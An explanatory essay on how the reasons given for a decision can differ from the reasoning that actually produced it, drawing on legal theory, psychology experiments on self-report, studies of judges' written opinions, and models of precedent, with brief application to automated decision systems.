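# Justification after the decision: how stated reasons can differ from actual reasoning, and why legal systems rely on them

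## How does justifying a decision differ from explaining how it was made?

A justification of a decision gives reasons meant to show that it is acceptable under some rule or standard, while an explanation describes how the decision came about. Courts, tax offices, benefit agencies and banks give reasons for much of what they decide, and readers tend to treat those reasons as both a defence of the outcome and a record of the thinking behind it, which they often are. But a decision can have a good defence that its maker never thought of, and a decision-maker can give an honest account of their thinking that contains nothing that would satisfy an appeal court.

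Legal theorists argued about the gap between stated reasons and actual reasoning in the first half of the twentieth century. It has become pressing again because software now makes or heavily influences decisions about loans, benefits and bail, and some of that software can also write fluent reasons for its output.

### The terms

Suppose a driver goes through a red light because he is arguing with someone on the phone and does not look up. The argument is an explanation of what he did. A complete explanation would include everything that made a difference to the outcome, so it might also have to mention the low sun, the bend before the junction and whatever started the argument. None of this defends what he did. Now suppose that a passenger in the back seat had stopped breathing, and that drivers may pass a red light in an emergency. The emergency is a justification, because it counts in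 favour of driving on whether or not the driver had noticed it. If he learns of it afterwards and tells the police that he drove through to reach the hospital, he is offering a rationalisation, which is a justification presented as the decider's actual reasoning when it was not. His claim about his own thinking is false, even though the reason he gives may be a perfectly good one.

Philosophers of action distinguish between motivating and normative reasons, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies the distinction to automated decisions. A motivating reason is a consideration that in fact moved the decider. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not it moved anyone. In the paper's example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van visiting his university because he knows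 that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. That motivating reason explains what he did but does not justify it, since he knew he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. The paper allows that John had a good reason in one narrow sense, because giving blood was an effective way of finding out. Whether his reason counts as good depends on whether the standard is what works for John or what he owes to the people who may receive his blood. If he had given blood because the hospitals were short of it, the shortage would have been both a motivating and a normative reason.

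Writers use the two terms differently, which causes confusion. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) treat an explanation as the part of a justification that gives the main factors behind a decision. The justification adds why the decision is right and just. This leaves no word for a defence based on something that didn't influence the decision, such as an emergency that the driver hadn't noticed. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) reserve "justification" for an account built to defend a decision, and contrast it with a good-faith explanation. That suits a paper about dishonest deciders, but honest judges defend their rulings too. As defined here, a justification need not describe how the decision was made, and it may be entirely sincere.

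### One decision, two texts

Consider an invented case. A woman receives a benefit, and under the rules payment stops if she misses an appointment unless she had "good cause". She misses one. There was a bus strike that day. The notice of the appointment had reached her two days before, and she had missed one earlier appointment. An official reads her file and stops the payment. Somebody who could see everything, including the inside of the official's head, might write this:

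> The official opened the file at ten to five. He had slept badly, and an hour earlier a caller had shouted at him. He first noticed that the claimant had missed an appointment before, which irritated him, and by the time he reached her note about the bus strike he was already inclined to stop the payment. He saw that the notice had reached her two days ahead and thought that was enough time to find another way in. He stopped the payment. If he had been rested, he would have paused over the strike and probably accepted it.

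The official himself writes this:

> The claimant missed her appointment. Payment stops after a missed appointment unless the claimant had good cause. She cites a bus strike. The notice reached her two days before the appointment, which left time to arrange other transport or ask for another date. She had missed one earlier appointment, so she knew she had to attend. The strike was not good cause, so payment stops.

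The official's tiredness was a cause of the decision but not a reason of any kind. He did not weigh it, and he would not have mentioned it if asked what he was thinking. The two days' notice appears in the causal account as something that moved him, and in his written reasons as something that counts in favour of stopping the payment. His written reasons are therefore partly faithful, because they include some of what produced the decision but omit the tiredness that tipped it.

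A manager who wants to know why claims decided late in the day go badly needs the causal account, as does anyone trying to predict what this official will do tomorrow. The claimant could use it to complain of careless treatment. But her money depends on whether a bus strike with two days' notice is good cause, and the causal account would not help her much with that question, because a tired official may still have answered it correctly. The written reasons give her specific points to answer. She might reply that no other transport runs from her village, that nobody at the office picks up the telephone, or that the earlier absence has nothing to do with this one.

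A factual error can also affect the two texts differently. If the official slept well, the causal account is false, but the written reasons are just as strong or weak as before. If the notice arrived on the morning of the appointment, the written reasons fail, while the causal account needs only a small correction to say that the official *believed* it came two days ahead.

In practice, nobody has a complete account of how a decision was made. Officials cannot observe everything that influenced them, and Babic and colleagues similarly argue that the real causes of a ruling may be unknown even to the judge who made it.

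A court's judgment is similar to the official's letter, but longer. It normally contains the facts as the judge finds them, the legal rule, the application of the rule to those facts, and the outcome. In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to review the decision, which that court has the power to correct. Babic and colleagues describe how appeal judges in American federal courts generally accept the facts as the trial court found them and look for legal errors. They ask whether the reasons in the opinion are sound. They may privately suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor leans towards the police, but that suspicion makes no legal difference, whereas evidence of a bribe would.

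### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science made a similar distinction for theories. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which the scientist gives the grounds for accepting it. A chemist may get the structure of a molecule from a dream, but her colleagues will ask what measurements support it.

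Richard Wasserstrom established the distinction in legal theory with *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He was trying to settle a dispute between legal formalists, who thought that judges largely apply rules to facts, and the American legal realists, who thought that judges respond to much besides rules and often find the rule afterwards. According to Silveira's *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (2014), Wasserstrom argued that the formalists had studied how judges justify decisions while the realists had studied how judges reach them, so they could both be right. Even if a realist establishes that the judge began with a hunch, a formalist can still ask whether the rule supports the ruling. Wasserstrom thought that legal theory should study how decisions are justified and leave aside how they are reached, and later theorists such as Neil MacCormick followed him.

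Some critics think this distinction is too sharp. Silveira draws on Bruce Anderson, who studied judges' own descriptions of how they had decided and found that they moved continually between questions, insights and tests. A judge who tests a possible ruling by asking whether she could defend it is looking for a justification while still making up her mind. Silveira therefore separates personal justification, by which a judge convinces herself, from interpersonal justification, which she offers to others, and he counts personal justification as part of discovery. That seems right, because if the official tried the argument about two days' notice on himself and found it convincing, the argument helped cause the decision it now defends. But even if the two activities overlap in time, what led the official to his decision and whether it is right under the rule remain separate questions, and a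 true answer to either can leave the other open.

Following Anderson, Silveira also lists what a complete statement of a judicial decision would contain: the relevant evidence and law, the judge's interpretation of both, her findings about which of them matter, the possible decisions, and the value judgment she used to choose among them. This goes beyond the facts, rule, application and outcome given in an ordinary judgment, chiefly because it includes the rulings the judge considered but did not make. It is still much less than a complete explanation, because it could leave out other influences on the decision, such as the judge's tiredness.

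### Three meanings of "post hoc"

Critics often dismiss stated reasons as "post hoc", Latin for "after this". They may mean that the decider wrote the reasons after choosing the outcome, that the reasons name considerations that did not produce the outcome, or that the decider supplied the reasons only after someone challenged the decision ("late reasons"). Small changes to the benefit case are enough to show how these meanings differ.

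Suppose the official decides on Monday because of the two days' notice. On Tuesday he writes down that reason and posts it with the decision. He wrote the reason after deciding, but it is accurate, and nobody had to ask for it.

Suppose he pastes a standard paragraph about adequate notice into the letter before he has decided anything. He then reads on, sees the earlier missed appointment, and stops the payment only because it irritates him. He sends the letter that afternoon. The reasons in it were written before he made the decision and before anyone challenged it, but they played no part in the decision.

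The official might instead work out his decision in writing. He makes notes about the strike, the notice and the earlier absence, and reaches his conclusion at the end. The office sends the claimant a single line stopping her payment and produces the notes only when she appeals. She receives his reasons after the decision, but he wrote them before he decided, and he based the decision on them.

How much each complaint matters depends on what the reasons are supposed to do. Babic and colleagues do not think a justification is necessarily flawed because someone composes it after the decision, since it offers normative reasons and is not a claim about what motivated anyone. They do criticise post hoc explainers, which are separate methods that describe a model's output after the fact and are not part of the model's own computation. Their main objection is that people look to these methods for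 the motivating reason and receive a rationalisation, not that the explanation comes afterwards.

### Where the line falls for algorithms

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces output that the decision is based on. It may include a scoring model, which takes facts about a person and returns a number, often a probability, that the software or an official compares with a threshold. It may also include a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model can draft a decision letter, and it may write intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before the final answer. The benefit office could use a scoring model to estimate how likely the claimant is to miss more appointments, and a language model to write to her.

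Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe a lender's scoring model that estimates the risk of default. An applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The score starts at 0.4. The low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is above the lender's limit, so the lender refuses the loan. If the breakdown is accurate, it explains the score, but not why the limit is where it is or why a steady job counts for so little against two defaults. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works.

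In *Beyond explainability* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguished explaining an algorithm's decision from justifying it. As Tajouri and colleagues describe their view, an explanation is descriptive and intrinsic to the system, transferring knowledge from the system to the person, while a justification is normative and extrinsic, because judging an outcome to be good requires appealing to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Henin and Le Métayer devised a formal model, Algocate, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes as an interactive tool for generating evidence for and against a decision.

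Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the approach with an exchange between a lender and an applicant. The lender says that her debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45 per cent and that its credit policy, which rests on national consumer-credit rules, bars loans above that level. She replies that she has just found a permanent job. The lender answers that the regulation exists to prevent over-indebtedness and that the same standard must apply to everyone. She may not be convinced, but they are now arguing about the rule and whether it should apply to her.

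Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer on two points. They deny that a justification must refer to an external norm, and they see justifying as an attempt to win the affected person's agreement through argument. Their case study is Parcoursup, the platform through which French school-leavers apply to university. Its designers maintain that it complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly do not dispute this, but they believe that a good student deserves the course of their choice, and citing the statute does not address that belief. Regional education authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year.

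Parcoursup is a fair objection to the view that naming a norm is enough to justify a decision, but it is weaker support for making assent the test. In one of the paper's own examples, a company's software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood, and the company tells them that it prefers to hire nearby to support the local economy. Many applicants might accept that. Tajouri and colleagues still treat the statement as strategic, since it may hide a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. If applicants could accept the statement and it would still be flawed, the flaw must be something other than a lack of assent. The obvious candidate is that the company has broken a standard, whatever the applicants think.

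## Do judges' written reasons show what moved them?

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, who had been a federal trial judge in Texas for just over ten years, described how he decided difficult cases. He studied all the material, thought it over and waited for a hunch about who should win, which he called an "intuitive flash of understanding". He then had to justify the hunch to himself and make it "pass muster with his critics", and the reasoning in his published opinions came from this later stage. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became an appeal judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like everyone else, usually start with a vague conclusion and work backwards to premises that support it. He thought the need for premises still acted as a check, because a judge who cannot find acceptable ones will normally drop the conclusion and try another.

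The legal realists Hutcheson and Frank claimed that a judge's hunch comes before her reasons, but those reasons may still be accurate. An experienced judge may see the right answer before she can say why, much as a doctor may recognise a disease on first seeing a patient, and the reasons she then works out may describe what she recognised. It would be more serious if judges' hunches were influenced by things they are legally required to ignore, such as whether a litigant is likeable, and their opinions left this out. Hutcheson and Frank argued largely from their own experience of courts, which could not show how often that happens.

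### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists have tested whether people in general know what moved them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed earlier experiments and added several small ones of their own. In the best-known experiment, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit or workmanship, for example. Nobody mentioned position, and when interviewers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

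Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is closer to a courtroom. Students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to like his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version found the same things irritating. The students denied that their feelings about him had affected these ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their responses from common ideas about what causes what, rather than observing them. That is why people who had not taken part in an experiment could often guess what the participants would say.

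Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that this test was unfair. Nisbett and Wilson could see the effect of position because they compared dozens of choices, whereas each shopper made only one. A shopper who looks from left to right, finds no difference and settles on the last pair may also be reporting her thoughts correctly when she says it seemed the best. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts much better while they are working on a task than when they explain afterwards why they did something. A judicial opinion falls between the two, because a judge may still be testing the result as she writes.

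Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and about a quarter when later suspicions are included. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Their reasons were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

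The experiment shows how easily people can produce a sincere justification for a decision that was not theirs. It is weaker evidence about decisions that were theirs, because a participant may have known why she chose one face and then forgotten within seconds which face it was. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall step by step how they had chosen, compared with about a third without that help. Judges also have a file to return to and usually care more about the outcome than someone comparing photographs. These studies make it plausible that a judge's honest account of her reasoning could be wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

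### One appeal, two defendants

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, used experiments with judges to test whether feelings about litigants influence their decisions. Such experiments usually give judges a short case summary and ask only for a ruling, so there are no written reasons to compare with the ruling. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, instead gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a fully argued appeal and explain their decision in a paragraph.

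The researchers slightly altered a case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. The defendant had been the most senior officer in the army of a country bordering Bosnia. He had organised weapons, fuel and pay for an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The two sides agreed on the facts, and that he had supported the group's war effort in general without aiming his help at the crimes. They disagreed only on whether aiding and abetting requires help that is "specifically directed" at a crime. If it does, he had to go free.

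Each judge received one of two defendants at random. Borislav Vuković was a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Ante Horvat was a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. A court may consider remorse when sentencing, but remorse years later has no bearing on whether someone committed the crime.

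Each judge also received one of two precedents, earlier decisions on a similar point. In *Vasiljević* the tribunal had described aiding and abetting as specifically directed help. In *Šainović* it had rejected that requirement. Neither decision was binding, because the facts were different and the remarks were arguably "dicta", comments that were not necessary to decide the earlier case. Law professors surveyed expected the precedent to affect the judges more than the defendant would.

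The opposite happened. The rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points, and Spamann and Klöhn calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The precedent had no detectable effect. The study's *Online Appendix* lists every decision, which gives these totals for convictions upheld:

| Precedent the judge received | Vuković (unsympathetic) | Horvat (sympathetic) |
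|---|---|---|
| *Vasiljević*, which helps the defendant | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| *Šainović*, which hurts the defendant | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 |
| Either | 13 of 15 | 7 of 17 |

Three judges apparently pressed the wrong button, since their written reasons argue for the opposite result. Correcting those entries reduces the gap to about 40 points.

Nothing in the written reasons suggests this pattern. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and others relied on the wording of the statute or on the consequences for military leaders. Spamann and Klöhn report that no judge mentioned the defendant's characteristics. This is very nearly true, though one judge who upheld Horvat's conviction did refer to "whatever remorse he expresses", but only to dismiss it.

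How the judges treated *Šainović* reveals more than whether they cited it. Eleven of the judges who received it discussed it. All five whose defendant was Vuković followed it, but three of the six whose defendant was Horvat did not. Two judges accepted that specific direction was unnecessary but still reversed Horvat's conviction, saying that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. Horvat's lawyers had not made this argument, and no judge used it to help Vuković. These numbers are far too small to establish a pattern, and a judge might sincerely hold that view of the evidence. But the opinions suggest how sympathy could affect a decision without appearing in the reasons, by making some legal arguments seem better than others.

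*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on this experiment. The students' decisions followed the law rather than their sympathies, while the judges' decisions did the reverse. Results from shoppers and students may therefore be a poor guide to judges, in either direction.

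### The later experiments

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They reported the results in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), later published as *Judges in the Lab* (2021). The total includes the American judges from the first study, so this is only partly an independent replication.

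The American judges might have ignored the precedents simply because they were weak. To address this, the researchers added a third precedent outside the United States, the tribunal's actual decision in the case they had borrowed, with the names changed. That decision had acquitted a defendant who had done exactly the same things, so it should have influenced the judges if any precedent would.

Judges upheld the conviction 9 percentage points more often for the unsympathetic defendant than for the sympathetic one, and 6 points less often with the precedent on identical facts than with the hostile one. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the defendant effect came close. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the defendant made no difference, was 0.06, and the conventional threshold is below 0.05. The judges upheld 81 per cent of convictions overall,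 perhaps because the crimes were so grave, and this left less room for effects of the defendant or the precedent to show.

The American judges are among the 299 and differed by 40 points or more, so the gap among everyone else must have been only about five or six points. The American figure may reflect something particular to American judges. It may also be an overestimate, which is common in small studies, and later work by Daniel Klerman and Spamann suggests that it is. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), they registered their plan in advance and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the result, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

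If judges cite the precedents that influence them, those who mention a precedent should be the ones whose decisions depend on it. In the seven-country study, the effect of precedent was about twice as large among the judges who mentioned it, at 10 or 11 points, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. A citation was at most a weak sign that the precedent had affected the outcome.

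### Making the law fit

*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports a series of experiments with Chinese judges. Liu and Li first confirmed that facts which should have been irrelevant could influence the judges. They then examined how the judges justified the resulting decisions, and identified four techniques. The invented benefit case can illustrate each one. Suppose that the official dislikes the claimant.

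He could interpret a legal standard to suit the result, by reading "good cause" to cover only events that made attending impossible. An official who liked her could read it to cover any sensible excuse.

An official could choose which rule to apply to a claimant. If the office has a separate rule that requires people with transport problems to telephone in advance, he might decide that her case falls under that rule, although a friendlier colleague would apply the general one.

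He could also find or deny a causal connection, or say what someone should have foreseen. For example, even though the strike stopped the buses, he could say that she missed the appointment because she failed to arrange a lift, and that anyone who relies on one bus should expect it to fail sometimes.

Finally, he could draw a different conclusion from an agreed fact. The earlier missed appointment might show that she does not take the rules seriously, or equally that she lives somewhere with unreliable transport.

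Honest officials and judges make all of these moves every day because they have to interpret rules and work out what the facts prove. Liu and Li could see a bias because they controlled the facts and compared groups of judges. A reader of a single decision cannot do that, so Liu and Li doubt that detailed reasons guarantee transparency. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* describes related experiments in which Chinese judges had to write their reasons before deciding.

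### Why the reasons and the causes differ

A judge may leave an influence out of her opinion because she is unaware of it. Nisbett and Wilson's work raises this possibility, and if it is right, she could sincerely swear that the defendant's character had nothing to do with her ruling. She may also know about the influence and conceal it. Judges have good reason to do so, because people expect them to put their feelings aside, and a judge who wrote that she had found the defendant repulsive would invite an appeal. When Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, was asked about the judge's heart at her confirmation hearing, she answered that "it's law all the way down", according to the Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog.

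Liu and Li mean concealment, since they describe judges as influenced by factors that they know they should not consider. Spamann and Klöhn's results fit either concealment or an influence that the judges did not notice. Their judges answered anonymously, which removed much of the usual motive for concealment, but people may not admit a bias even when they are anonymous. Telling judges to be more candid could help with concealment, but it would do little about an influence they cannot detect.

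When a panel decides a case, its written reasons may be a compromise. Suppose three tribunal members hear the benefit claimant's appeal. One believes a bus strike is always good cause, another thinks two days' notice was too short, and the third will restore her payment only if the decision covers only people in villages with a single bus route. They publish reasons based on the single bus route, which persuaded one member and which the other two merely tolerate. The reasons do not describe the whole panel's thinking, although nobody was biased or lied about a fact. The judges in these experiments all decided alone, so compromise explains none of the differences described above.

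Conventions about what belongs in an opinion can also lead judges to leave out what influenced them. The clearest example is China, where the Supreme People's Court tells judges not to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small number of officially selected "Guiding Cases". Most Chinese judges surveyed have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (2019), Liu, Klöhn and Spamann gave 48 Chinese judges a war-crimes appeal to decide, along with a precedent. Of those given a precedent on identical facts, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent in the two groups given weaker precedents. A computer log showed that the judges spent 13 per cent of their time reading the precedent and 4 per cent reading the statute, but only 29 per cent mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

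The omitted influence in this case was a respectable one, which an American judge would have cited as a strong point in favour of her ruling. Most of the American judges discussed precedents that had no measurable effect on their decisions, while most of the Chinese judges did not discuss the precedents, one of which had a large effect. The comparison is not exact, because the American judges never received the strongest precedent, but it does show that the content of written reasons depends heavily on what people in the local legal culture expect to see in them. Spamann and colleagues conclude that judicial opinions are "at least problematic" as evidence of how judges think.

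### From the group to the individual judge

These findings are easy to overstate. The American experiment had 32 participants, and a standard calculation from the totals in the table gives a plausible range of roughly 15 to 70 points for the gap. The two defendants differed in nationality, war record and later conduct as well as in remorse, so nobody can tell which of these the judges responded to. The case was also unusual for a federal judge, since the law was unfamiliar, there was no hearing and no colleague to argue with, and nobody would be imprisoned or released. One participant wrote that the outcome could have been "completely different" with the usual time for review. A judge with weeks to work on an opinion has more opportunity to discover that no good argument supports an attractive conclusion, which is the check that Frank described.

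Spamann and colleagues reply that courts do decide many ordinary cases in about an hour, with a single judge and no hearing, and that their participants concentrated hard. They also accept that precedent clearly controls some decisions. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the American constitution protects same-sex marriage, lower courts that had decided otherwise followed the ruling. Their doubts concern cases where earlier decisions are relevant but leave the judge room to decide either way.

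Even a large and reliable effect would not show which opinions were unfaithful. If the American figures are accurate, and dislike of a defendant only ever makes a judge more likely to uphold a conviction, then about 45 judges in every hundred would have decided differently if they had received the other defendant. Of the 13 judges who upheld Vuković's conviction, about seven would have acquitted Horvat and six would have convicted him too. The experiment can only estimate how many judges are in each group, because the seven presumably wrote the same sort of paragraph as the six. With the 9-point gap from the larger study, fewer decisions would have depended on the defendant, and the opinions behind them would be just as hard to pick out.

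It also does not follow that the seven were rationalising. A judge who disliked Vuković might have read the argument that *Vasiljević* was only dicta, found it convincing and upheld the conviction because of it. She might have found the same argument weak if the defendant had been Horvat. Her stated reason did move her, so it is a motivating reason, but her account omits the dislike that made it look so strong, just as the benefit official's letter left out his tiredness.

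To show that a stated reason had no effect on a decision, an experimenter has to change the reason and see whether the decision changes. Giving judges one of two opposite precedents came close to this. One American judge who upheld a conviction wrote "based my decision largely on the precedent set", meaning *Šainović*. But judges who received the other precedent, *Vasiljević*, upheld convictions about as often (nine of fourteen, against eleven of eighteen with *Šainović*). Some of those who said they were following *Šainović* would therefore probably have reached the same result without it. Seven of the nine *Vasiljević* judges who upheld convictions explained why that precedent did not control the case, and if it had no effect on them, that part of their reasons was accurate.

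## How can the same facts support opposite decisions, each properly justified?

The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment all had the same agreed account of what the defendant had done. Some upheld the conviction and others reversed it, and most gave reasons a lawyer would take seriously. Sympathy may explain which way a particular judge went, but not why respectable arguments were available for both outcomes. Even a judge with no sympathies would have had those arguments available.

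A justification shows that a decision has support under a rule, without showing that the opposite decision lacks support. This can seem odd because judgments often look like proofs, and two sound proofs cannot reach opposite conclusions. The official could set out his reasons for stopping the benefit as a proof. Payment stops after a missed appointment unless the claimant had good cause. She missed an appointment. A bus strike is not good cause when the claimant has known about the appointment for two days. Therefore payment stops.

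The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But if the official replaces the third premise with its opposite, an equally valid argument keeps the payment going. The decision therefore depends on the third premise, which neither the agreed facts nor the rule supplies. The official has to supply it himself and defend it with reasons that make it more or less convincing, and there can be such reasons on both sides.

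### The claimant's case, decided twice

The official's original letter did not explain what he took "good cause" to mean. With that added, his case for stopping the payment is this:

> "Good cause" means an obstacle that a claimant who took the duty seriously could not have overcome. The claimant had two days to plan around the strike, and she knew from her earlier absence that she had to attend. She therefore did not have good cause, and payment stops.

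A colleague with the same file might write this:

> "Good cause" means an obstacle that would keep a sensible person from attending. The claimant needed a bus, and none were running. She had only two days to find another way to travel, and the rule does not require claimants to have backup transport. Her earlier absence does not show why she missed this appointment. She had good cause, and payment continues.

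Both writers keep to the facts and the rule, but they read a vague term differently, give different weight to the two days, and disagree about whether the earlier absence matters. Where two rules compete, they could also disagree about which one applies. Liu and Li's biased judges used much the same room for disagreement, but unbiased officials have it too.

The facts and the rule still exclude many justifications. A letter stopping the payment because the claimant was rude on the telephone would fail, since rudeness has no bearing on good cause. So would a letter falsely claiming that the buses were running. In an easy case, the facts and the rule exclude every justification for one of the outcomes. If the claimant had been unconscious in hospital, for example, the official could not have properly justified stopping her payment.

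### A gun traded for cocaine

Appeal court judges regularly agree on the facts of a case but disagree on how to decide it. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), John Angus Smith offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon in exchange for two ounces of cocaine. A federal statute imposed an extra 30 years in prison on anyone who "uses" such a weapon during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The Supreme Court had to decide whether trading a gun counts as using it.

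Six justices held that trading a gun for drugs counts as "using" it. Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for them that dictionaries define "use" broadly enough to include employing something as payment. She added that a neighbouring part of the statute treated guns as "used" in crimes that consisted of trading them, and that Congress had wanted to keep guns and drugs apart, whatever role the gun played. Antonin Scalia wrote for the three dissenters that using a thing ordinarily means using it for its intended purpose. He gave the example that someone who asks whether you use a cane is not asking whether you display your grandfather's walking stick in the hall. He also argued that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

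O'Connor's reading fits the rest of the statute better, and Scalia's fits the way people talk. Courts accept both kinds of fit as grounds for interpreting a statute, but they have no further rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist, thought this was the normal situation. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (1950), he listed 28 pairs of opposing canons, the maxims that courts cite when they interpret statutes, and labelled them "thrust" and "parry", as in fencing. One thrust is that a court must apply plain language as it stands. The parry is that it need not do so if the literal reading would be absurd or defeat the statute's purpose. Another thrust is that a statute that names some things excludes others, and the parry is that the things named may only be examples. If the benefit rules gave illness and bereavement as instances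 of good cause, the official could use the thrust to exclude strikes and the claimant could use the parry to include them. Llewellyn concluded that a canon cannot settle a disputed case by itself, so advocates have to persuade the court by other means that their reading makes sense.

Scalia later objected, in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), that Llewellyn had exaggerated the conflict, because some of the parries were never accepted canons and others only state exceptions to the thrust. He was right that a presumption and its exception do not contradict each other. But a court that accepts both must still decide whether a result is absurd enough for the exception to apply, and competent judges may disagree about that.

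### What past decisions rule out

Earlier decisions can remove some of this freedom. The philosopher John Horty explains how in his reason model of precedent, which describes every case by its factors, the facts that favour one side or the other. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of all the factors present, the outcome, and the court's reason, which is the set of factors favouring the winner that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out these definitions formally.

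Each decision produces a rule that later cases with the factors in the court's reason should be decided for the same side. The rule is defeasible, meaning a later court can depart from it if the new case has further factors favoring the other side. The decision also ranks reasons. If a court decides for one side because of reason *U*, the decision establishes that *U* outweighs every set *V* of the losing side's factors that were present in the case, written *V* < *U*. Any larger reason that contains *U* also outweighs *V*.

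A collection of past cases, or case base, is inconsistent if one case establishes *V* < *U* and another establishes *U* < *V*. If the case base is consistent, a court may decide a new case either way, as long as the decision and its reason together keep it consistent.

The benefit case needs four factors. *T* (transport failed) and *C* (a child was ill) favour the claimant. *N* (at least two days' notice) and *E* (an earlier absence) favour stopping payment. Suppose the office has decided two earlier cases, Adams and Brown:

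| Case | For the claimant | For stopping | Decision | Main priority set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | *T* | *N* | Continue, because of *T* | {*N*} < {*T*} |
| Brown | *C* | *N*, *E* | Stop, because of *E* | {*C*} < {*E*} |
| The present claimant | *T* | *N*, *E* | Open | |

The official can decide either way without contradicting the earlier cases. If he continues payment because transport failed, he ranks *N* and *E*, separately and together, below *T*. Adams had already ranked *N* below *T*, and Brown concerned a child's illness, so this conflicts with neither case. If he stops payment because of the notice and the earlier absence together, he ranks *T* below *N* and *E* combined ({*T*} < {*N*, *E*}). This is consistent with Adams, which settled only that notice *by itself* does not outweigh a transport failure.

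However, he may not give the notice alone as his reason for stopping payment, because that would establish {*T*} < {*N*}, the reverse of the priority in Adams. The model therefore restricts the reasons he can give even where it leaves the outcome open. His original letter satisfies the model only if he meant the earlier absence to count as well as the two days' notice.

We can now add a third past case, Clark, in which the claimant's train was cancelled and her child was ill. She too had at least two days' notice and an earlier absence. The office continued her payment and wrote that the cancelled train was enough reason to do so. This establishes {*N*, *E*} < {*T*}. The official could stop the present claimant's payment only if *N*, *E* or both together outweighed *T*. Under Clark, all of these rank below *T*, so the official must continue the payment.

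Clark's outcome alone would not have had this effect. Horty also describes a result model, in which only the factors and the outcome count, not the court's stated reason. Under this model, a precedent binds a later court only if the new case has at least the factors that supported the earlier winner and no additional factors against. The present claimant has no sick child, so her case is weaker than Clark's and the official could still stop her payment. The written reason in Clark, that the train was enough, commits the office to continuing it.

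In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and amending rules. Each court settles only the comparison its case raises and leaves the others to later courts. The Supreme Court used this freedom in *Watson v. United States* (2007), holding unanimously that someone who *receives* a gun as payment for drugs does not "use" it. The decision did not overrule *Smith*, though Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the outcome, said she would have done so.

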